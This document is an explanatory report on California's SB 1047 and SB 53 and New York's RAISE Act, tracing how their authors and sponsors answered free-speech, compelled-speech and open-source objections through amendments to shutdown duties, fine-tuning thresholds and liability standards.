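# How frontier AI bill sponsors and safety advocates answered free-speech and open-source objections

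## The three bills and the objections they met

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills on the risk that the largest artificial intelligence models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the disabling of a power grid. California legislators wrote SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York legislators wrote the RAISE Act in 2025. All three passed their legislatures, but Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The other two are law, the RAISE Act in a version that New York's governor and legislature rewrote after it passed. Congress had passed no comparable statute at the time, so much of the argument over how far government may regulate such models took place in Sacramento and Albany. A good part of it concerned free speech and open-source software. Opponents said the bills would restrict the publication of code and burden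 developers who give their models away.

### Authors and sponsoring groups

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and an outside organisation that formally backs the bill, and often helps draft it, is called its sponsor. New Yorkers use "sponsor" for the legislator, which causes some confusion in press coverage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who had earlier written the state's net neutrality law, carried both California bills. Alex Bores in the State Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the State Senate, both Democrats from New York City, carried New York's RAISE Act. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the act, Bores became the first named target of Leading the Future, a political spending committee backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

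Three groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, since renamed Encode, organises young people. Economic Security California Action came to the bill through its concern with corporate power. In Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, its director, Teri Olle, defended the measure as a way to "hold Big Tech accountable". The Secure AI Project joined Encode and Economic Security California Action in sponsoring SB 53. None of the four groups had its roots in open-source software or civil liberties, so the bills' authors had few allies with standing in either field when critics from both began to write letters.

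### Weights, fine-tuning and compute thresholds

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the model answers a question. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as data runs through the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main products. It can then refuse a customer, quickly add a filter, or switch the model off. A company can instead publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People debating the three bills usually call such a model open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because a developer may publish the weights and withhold the training data and code.

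Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It usually takes far less computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, and someone else might use it to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. Both uses require access to the weights, which everyone has with an open-weight model.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Each copy runs without contacting the developer, and its holder can copy it again and pass it on. The developer can close its own download page, but that doesn't affect existing copies, and nobody keeps a list of them. A recall, a shutdown order or a late safety fix therefore fails because the developer has no way to apply it to those copies.

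The sponsors also needed a rule for deciding which models were large enough to regulate, one that a developer could apply before any testing. They chose compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and all three bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047 defines a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

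The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's April 2024 hearing, gives Wiener's reasons for the compute threshold. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that safety tests had already turned up warning signs in the largest models of the time, which had used only about 10^25 operations. He therefore considered it prudent to require tests of any model trained with at least ten times as much compute. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce answered that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one and that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year. The coalition was right that compute is only a proxy for danger, but developers can calculate compute in advance, which they can't do for danger itself.

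All three bills used financial thresholds as well as compute thresholds. SB 1047 as passed applied only where training had also cost more than $100 million, and SB 53 and the final RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Few universities or start-ups come near either figure. The open-source objections still concerned small developers as well as large ones, because small developers build on the weights that large ones release.

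### What the bills required and what became of them

SB 1047 went the furthest of the three bills. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed, the developer of a covered model (one above the compute and cost thresholds) had to secure the weights against theft before training began, write and publish a safety and security protocol, and build the capability for a "full shutdown" of the model. It then had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, or harms of comparable gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. For a violation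 that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. Senator Scott Wiener had amended the bill several times before it passed, partly to satisfy open-source developers. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024, by 49 votes to 15 on Wiener's count, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) questioned whether the cost and number of computations, rather than a system's actual risks, should decide which models the state regulates. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark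 AI Bill*, Wiener complained that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill.

SB 53 began as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the main provisions were added, so the unanimous vote is little guide to the later controversy. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened a working group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, dated 9 July, announced amendments based on that report. The final law requires large developers to publish and follow a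 framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It does not include SB 1047's bar on risky releases. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists the September votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

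The RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 when it passed both houses in Albany on 12 June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to publish a safety protocol and prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, about a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. She signed on the condition that lawmakers agree to amendments, and the resulting text closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier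 AI Models* (2026) puts its maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million and notes one departure from SB 53, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and in November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

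### Four objections and three responses

Opponents complained of many things, cost and vague drafting among them. Four of their objections concern speech and open source.

1. Limits on releasing weights restrict the publication of code. The provision at issue was the bar on risky releases in SB 1047 and in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which defined "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. In constitutional terms the charge is one of prior restraint, a government rule that blocks speech before publication and that US courts almost never allow.

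2. Limits on dangerous outputs restrict speech. SB 1047 counted among its critical harms large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had provided "precise instructions", although it made an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

3. Mandatory reports compel speech. All three bills require developers to publish accounts of the risks they see and of what they do about them. Compelled speech is the legal term for a government rule that forces a person or company to say or publish something.

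4. Open developers become answerable for copies they do not control. A stranger may download a model, strip out its safeguards and do harm with it, and the critics feared that the law would then come after the original developer.

The last of these objections depended partly on the wording of SB 1047, which changed. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a "kill switch" that had to stop a model "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices". No developer of open weights could have built one. The text that passed in August required full shutdown only of models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, this excluded copies of released weights held by others. Other duties had no such limit. The developer still had to take reasonable care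 that "covered model derivatives" would not cause critical harm, and the definition of a derivative included unmodified copies and many fine-tuned ones. Meta, for example, would not have had to shut down a stranger's copy of a covered model, but it would have had to consider what the stranger might do with the weights before releasing them. The two sides never agreed on whether this was an ordinary duty of care or an impossible one.

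The legislators and the sponsoring groups answered the four objections in three ways. They conceded by changing the bill to meet an objection, rebutted by arguing that critics had misread the text or the Constitution, and tried to recruit the objectors, or people the objectors would listen to, into the coalition. A single move could do more than one of these. For example, the April version of SB 1047 placed oversight in a division of the state's technology department, while the final version created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and reserved one seat for a member of the open-source community.

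## What civil-liberties groups objected to, and what trade groups objected to

Two organisations wrote to the California Senate Judiciary Committee about SB 1047 in March 2024. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, opposed the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco non-profit that defends civil liberties online, offered to support it if Scott Wiener changed it. Neither letter made a First Amendment argument, and EFF's did not mention open source. Chamber of Progress and a few commentators made the free-speech case against the bill later. Proving the bill constitutional would therefore have done little to satisfy EFF.

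### EFF's letter of 26 March 2024

EFF wrote about an early text of the bill, which required the developer of a covered model to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the model would not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", roughly an ability that would make a critical harm much easier to cause. The developer certified the finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

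EFF (2024) first objected to undefined terms. The bill required developers to report any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model acting on its own, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also counted any threat of "comparable severity" to the listed ones as hazardous, and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what metric. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, calling some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague". Wiener had dropped the phrase about unsafe behavior by June, but the "comparable severity" clause remained in the final bill.

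EFF accepted that developers should assess the risks of their systems. It objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, which it described as punishment for "failing to predict the future correctly". The bill gave developers 30 days to report a good-faith error, but EFF doubted that problems would appear so quickly. EFF overstated the danger somewhat, since perjury in California requires a statement that the signer knows to be false. But because the key terms were so loose, a developer could reasonably worry about having to prove to a prosecutor that its mistake was honest.

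EFF also wrote that developers cannot control what other people do with their models, and it borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A developer can therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The example fits SB 1047 loosely, because the bill would have covered phishing only if it led to a disaster on the scale the bill described. It is still the closest EFF came to a speech argument, since it shows how a rule against harmful text can suppress harmless text, but EFF used it only to illustrate imprecise drafting.

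Its privacy complaint was about a rule for companies that operate large computing clusters. The bill required them to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the attorney general on request. According to the Senate committee's staff, the details to collect included credit card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and internet addresses. Hardly any individuals buy that much computing power, so the rule would have exposed few people's private information.

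Cluster operators also had to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. EFF thought the bill left unclear when state officials could demand a shutdown, and warned of "troublesome government control over models" that people might be using lawfully. According to Senate staff, the attorney general could seek a court order, including one to delete a model and its weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. EFF was right that the bill was unclear, because that limit applied to lawsuits and did not settle who could declare an emergency and tell a cluster operator to act.

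EFF's position was "support if amended", which in the California legislature means that a group will back a bill only if its author makes named changes. EFF asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, with enough state money to keep it independent of the companies it would compete with. That change would have removed nearly everything the sponsors wanted, and fixing the definitions, the perjury clause and the customer-records provisions would not have met EFF's request. EFF also thought that concern with distant catastrophes drew attention from harms that AI was already causing.

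### The June 2024 register of positions

In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the organisations that had written to it about the bill, grouped by position. The only two under "Support If Amended" were EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. Most of the 19 opponents were trade associations, including TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. Some had little to do with AI, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadworks equipment. The Civil Justice Association of California represents businesses that want to limit lawsuits and is not a civil-liberties group, despite its name. Two more industry groups, BSA and California Life Sciences, were listed as "Oppose Unless Amended".

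The register lists no civil-liberties group or open-source foundation among the opponents. It is only a partial guide to opinion, because it omits anyone who did not write in and gives no reasons for the positions it lists. The Senate committee's April list, for example, shows nine trade groups in opposition but omits EFF, even though EFF had addressed its letter to the committee's chair.

The best-known complaint from the Chamber of Commerce's coalition was that the bill put developers in a "catch-22", because they had to test a model to find out whether it was safe but could not train it until they had decided that it was. Senate staff thought the coalition had misread the bill, since a developer only had to determine whether it could make the safety finding, and if it could not, it could still train the model under a safety protocol. But Assembly staff found the arrangement confusing,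 and their committee removed the finding, by then renamed a "limited duty exemption". This made every covered model subject to the full duties, which the coalition had not wanted.

The coalition's other main complaint was that developers would find it harder to release models openly, because they would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they could not control. It wrote that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. In a letter of 8 May, it had also argued that the duty to report safety incidents was incompatible with open release, because a developer would have to monitor everyone who used the model. EFF had made the same point about control without mentioning open source. As a remedy, EFF wanted the state to build a computing cluster, while the coalition wanted it to leave the subject to the federal government.

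### The claim of prior restraint

In its March letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) called the bill's certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable" and argued that the state should pursue people who misuse AI instead of those who develop it. Like EFF, it praised CalCompute. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the group's later campaign page, added the constitutional argument that the Supreme Court treats programming language as protected speech and that the bill was an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech".

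The page does not identify the provision that imposes the restraint. The word "creation" suggests the duties that applied before training, although the bar on risky releases would fit the doctrine better. The cases it cites are also weak support. The Supreme Court protected indecent material on the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* and violent video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, but it did not decide in either case whether computer code is speech.

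Jess Miers, a former legal counsel at Chamber of Progress, cited a better precedent, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, written while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. In that 1990s case, courts held that export controls on encryption code violated the First Amendment. Miers used it to argue that limits on developing and releasing models could infringe a "constitutional right to code". She also made a version of the compelled-speech objection, arguing that mandatory reporting makes companies more guarded about what they disclose. However, her account of the bill was unreliable. It included the positive safety determination, which legislators had removed by then, and described Google's BERT, a small language model from 2018, as a covered model.

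Some critics went further, raising an objection too broad for a sponsor to resolve by amending a bill. Will Rinehart, in AEI's *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, referred to "the First Amendment problems with all AI regulation".

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes critics of the bill as treating a model's weights or its outputs as protected speech. Chamber of Progress made only the argument about code, while Miers made both arguments.

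Even the bill's ideological opponents did not always object on constitutional grounds. In June 2024 a coalition of free-market think tanks, including the International Center for Law & Economics and the American Consumer Institute, warned of a "chilling effect on AI research and development", a warning Chamber of Progress quoted on its page. The term "chilling effect" comes from free-speech law, but the coalition applied it to innovation and economic growth and made no First Amendment argument. It conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but feared that developers who had to give guarantees before training and faced liability afterwards would gradually stop releasing open models near the frontier.

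### The ENFORCE Act: civil-liberties groups on code as speech

Civil-liberties groups did argue in 2024 that code is speech, but they were objecting to a different bill, the ENFORCE Act. That bill, then before Congress, would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. Anyone abroad can download what a developer posts online, so the department could in effect have banned online publication. On 21 May the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object.

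The groups relied on *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If that protection applied, the government would have to show that the risks were more than speculative and that the bill was narrowly tailored to them. The groups doubted that it could. The bill listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control only as examples of the dangers it covered, and the groups knew of no solid evidence that the AI models of May 2024 appreciably increased any of these.

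The groups hedged their argument. They wrote that the ENFORCE Act "may" raise First Amendment concerns, and acknowledged a debate over whether publishing some parts of a model counts as speech. They cited the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that weights are only instructions for a machine. His argument did less damage to their case because the bill covered entire systems, including source code that people had written. They also noted that courts had upheld narrower export controls on technical data about munitions. They asked Congress only to make sure that an existing exemption for published software would cover open AI systems, not to abandon the bill.

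EFF signed this letter eight weeks after writing about SB 1047, and its lawyers had represented Bernstein in the 1990s, so it certainly knew the First Amendment argument, but it gave Wiener no such objection to answer in March. It may have thought that complaints about drafting would be more persuasive to a state committee, or that the status of model weights was too uncertain.

### What the open-source organisations wanted

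Open-source organisations made their fullest statement on 8 August 2024, three weeks before the final vote, when Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly to Wiener. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. According to Mozilla (2024), the three also sent the letter to Assembly members and the governor's office.

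They made four requests, none of them constitutional.

- They wanted a clearer standard of "reasonable assurance". The bill explained only that it did not mean full or practical certainty.
- They asked Wiener to reconsider duties that made developers vouch for other people's conduct, especially where others had modified the model. The maker of a word processor, they wrote, cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. A developer that tried to police its users would also invade their privacy.
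- They objected to the Frontier Model Division's power to reset the compute threshold from 2027, and wanted the law to require regular updates as models proved safe.
- They found the definition of open source too narrow, because many developers publish weights with legal or technical restrictions on their use.

The request about modified models was central to the dispute, because no wording of the bill could give a developer control over copies it had released. The worry about the threshold was weaker, because the Assembly committee had left the division no power to change the $100 million cost threshold, which already excluded nearly all universities and start-ups. But the June text had no such minimum for fine-tuned models, and small developers do a lot of fine-tuning. The definition of open source mattered mainly for an advisory committee and possible tax incentives.

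After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but repeated the objection to the threshold power and asked Newsom to pursue alternatives. Companies with a stake in open models made similar complaints. Writing as head of public policy at Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Brooks (2024) argued in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might unintentionally suppress open releases. The AI Alliance, an industry and research coalition launched by IBM and Meta, complained of "undue burdens" on open-source development and later opposed New York's RAISE Act on similar grounds.

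The main objections to SB 1047 attacked these provisions:

| Objector | Objection | Provision attacked |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | Key terms have no definition | Safety incidents and hazardous capabilities |
| EFF | Developers face criminal penalties for wrong predictions | Safety determination under penalty of perjury |
| EFF | The state can obtain customer records and may be able to order shutdowns | Duties of computing-cluster operators |
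| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Developers must judge a model before training it | Limited duty exemption |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Developers answer for copies they do not control | Full shutdown, liability and incident reporting |
| Chamber of Progress | The state restrains speech in advance | None named |
| Think-tank coalition | Open models near the frontier will gradually disappear | Limited duty exemption, combined with liability |
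| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Developers cannot vouch for what others do with a model | Reasonable assurance, as applied to derivatives |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | A state office can redraw the bill's scope | Frontier Model Division's power over thresholds |

### FIRE and CDT

Two organisations that might have led a free-speech campaign against the bills apparently took no public position on any of the three. One is the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which litigates free-speech cases and often writes about AI laws. Its December 2024 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI*, criticised California's law on election deepfakes but did not mention SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than three months earlier. FIRE's early 2025 survey, *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment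 problems*, does not mention any of the three bills either, although it predates the main provisions of SB 53.

A critic could still draw on FIRE's general views. In a January 2025 statement, FIRE (2025) objected to a Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination that would have made developers publish regular risk reports. It argued that such a duty raises First Amendment concerns when it applies to a model's expressive output, and cited a federal court ruling against a similar reporting rule for social media companies. A year later, with SB 53 in force and the RAISE Act signed, FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) criticised broad AI laws that compel disclosures or lead developers to restrict what their models can do, but it still named neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act. Reports on catastrophic risk differ from reports on discrimination or content moderation, and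 FIRE has not publicly argued that the same reasoning covers them.

CDT, which had signed the ENFORCE Act letter, had its closest engagement with the bills in April 2025, when it commented on the draft report of the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. CDT (2025) commended the group's "thoughtful exploration" of the policy issues. Business groups remained the visible opposition. When SB 53 came before it that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named five organisations that opposed the bill outright or wanted amendments: Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

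## The case for conceding: how SB 1047 was amended for open-source developers

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 22 August 2024. Three sets of amendments contained most of the concessions to open-source developers. Wiener made the first in the 5 June text, after the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the second later that month. The third came on 15 August, when the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

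### Why Wiener and the sponsors conceded

In an open letter of 20 May, Wiener (2024) invited AI developers to help "make this bill as good as it can be" and noted that more than three months remained for amendments. At a town hall soon afterwards, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said "We're not looking to cover startups" and "I want this to be light touch". Ari Kagan, who spoke there for the sponsor Economic Security, said the bill was aimed at "a very narrow group of developers". On that view, any duty that fell on a volunteer or a start-up was a drafting fault that the sponsors could remove without giving up anything they wanted.

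The shutdown duty fits this reasoning best. Wiener said in an interview that open-source developers, one after another, had named it among their main worries. They were right, because a developer cannot shut down a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. Requiring them to do so would not have made anyone safer, so Wiener could concede the point while giving up little.

Wiener's record of accepting amendments also meant he could fairly ask his critics to name the ones they wanted. In a letter of 1 July to the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) wrote that he was eager to see detailed proposals from them, "which, to date, I have not received".

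The case for conceding is weaker where critics objected to something the sponsors needed. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a bill that ignored fine-tuned copies would have missed one of the more likely ways a disaster could happen. Wiener could narrow the original developer's responsibility for those copies, but he was not willing to end it.

### The text of 5 June

Before June, "full shutdown" covered every copy of a model on computers "within the custody, control, or possession of a person", and a person could be anyone. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, shows that the amendment replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. Another clause excluded models obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This describes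 an ordinary open licence, which anyone accepts by downloading the weights. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the clause as a response to the fear that only closed models could comply. Wiener limited the reporting of safety incidents in the same way, so developers no longer had to report what happened to copies they did not control.

The second change limited a company's responsibility for fine-tuned versions of its model. The bill had treated every model built on another as a "derivative", so a company that released its model's weights had to guard against misuse of all later versions, however much work others had put into them. The June text ended this responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. It also required the company to give fine-tuners enough information to determine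 whether they had exceeded that threshold.

Wiener also narrowed the definition of a covered model. The March text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as one that was. The June text dropped the performance clause and required a model to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz regretted this change most, because the old definition would have covered smaller models as training methods improved, and larger models would now become exempt as computing got cheaper.

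The last of the June changes relaxed the standard of proof for developers who wanted an exemption. They had to provide "reasonable assurance" that their model did not have a hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it did.

### The committee amendments of June

The Assembly committee took up the bill on 18 June and rewrote much of it. Its staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the licence clause was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the committee replaced the definition of full shutdown. The term now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Staff explained that a company could build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model, and that downloaded open models would not contain a kill switch.

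The new definition was still flawed because its wording about control applied only to derivatives. By August that wording also applied to covered models, so *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, could accurately state that the duty "exempts most open-source models". On 19 August, however, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted a critic's old complaint that developers would have to shut down "all derivative models". The same passage described the bill as covering models of "similar performance", a clause Wiener had dropped in June.

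The committee also replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power became the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that followed. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two rules are close, since 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the old rule would have made the fine-tuner responsible only after 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about eight times the fixed threshold. The change therefore helped companies that released very large models.

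Committee staff doubted that the original developer could meet its duty even below the new threshold. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The bill, however, held the developer responsible for fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original computing power. Staff wrote of such a far-reaching guarantee, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division revise both operation thresholds from 2027, which gave a state office power over the bill's scope, as the open-source groups later complained.

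Some of the June amendments made the bill stricter. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them, so a developer could have copied its own model to another machine and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives." Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff thought this might only require developers to try, and the committee changed it to a plain prohibition. The amendments also made outside audits compulsory rather than optional.

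### The amendments of 15 August

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face sent their joint letter a week before the last major round of changes. Some of that round came from Anthropic, as Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, published a list of the amendments with the reasons for them. The main changes in wording since the June committee text were these:

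| Subject | June committee text | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | Provides "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a dangerous model | Meets the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Link between model and harm | "caused or enabled" | "caused or materially enabled" |
| Annual filing | Certification "under penalty of perjury" | "statement of compliance" |
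| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | Government Operations Agency, with a board of nine |
| Publication of the safety protocol | None; the developer sends a copy to the Division | The developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Exempt information | "otherwise publicly accessible" | "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" |

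The amendments removed the perjury clause, a complete concession on one of EFF's chief complaints. Calvin noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on false documents would still apply to the new statements. Even From the New World's bitterly hostile commentary, *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, accepted that the bill had "genuinely improved" on criminal liability.

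The change from assurance to care was also substantial. A developer giving "reasonable assurance" vouches for how its model will turn out, but "reasonable care" concerns only how the developer behaves. It is the ordinary test for negligence, and courts have long experience in applying it. The final text lists four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
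- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated the risks

This standard was clearer, as the open-source groups had requested, although the bill describes the four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive".

The word "materially" was meant to exclude small contributions to a disaster. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges often ask whether harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a released model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, in which case the original developer would not be responsible. But few criminals can spend $100 million on training a model, so the test would seldom help a developer in this way. It would help more where an equally capable model was already available elsewhere.

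Abolishing the Frontier Model Division was only a partial concession. The Division would have collected fees, reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and advised on emergencies. Calvin wrote that the Government Operations Agency took over its three most important tasks, which were revising the operation thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill from the beginning, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division "still exists in all but name". From the New World went further and wrongly said the Division had been renamed the Board of Frontier Models. The June text already had both bodies, with the board in charge of the Division. But Ball was right about the power that most worried open-source developers, since a state agency could still change the operation thresholds every year.

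The amendments weakened some enforcement powers and strengthened others. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek an injunction only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety, while civil penalties had no such limit. The final text applied the limit to penalties and removed it from injunctions. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would remain hard to obtain. The final text also no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies, but it let courts order "any other relief" they thought appropriate, so a judge could still have ordered a company to withdraw a model.

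Several smaller amendments addressed complaints from companies. Developers could wait until before a model's release to record their specific tests, instead of having to specify them before training. They no longer had to publish a uniform price list, and contractors could use a developer's internal whistleblower system instead of setting up their own. In exchange, auditors faced binding rules and fines for misrepresentation, and the final text required the first audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

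### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^26 operations for $100 million and releases the weights. Three other people fine-tune copies, spending $1 million, $12 million and $30 million on computing power. At the same price per operation, they buy 10^24, 1.2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Some of the bill's limits apply only to amounts above the stated figure, so each number here should be read as very slightly more than the round one. If one of the fine-tuned models later helped to cause a critical harm, the duty to have guarded against it would have fallen on these parties:

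| Cost of fine-tuning | March text | 5 June text | June committee text | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Company | Company | Company | Probably the company |
| $12 million | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| $30 million | Company | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |

The table shows only who owed the duty. To win in court, the attorney general would still have had to prove that the party broke it and that the breach mattered. The people who carried out the attack would have remained liable for their own acts under other laws. Responsibility did not pass entirely to the person who spent $30 million, because the final text still required the company to consider in its safety protocol whether others could use its model to "create another covered model" that might cause a critical harm.

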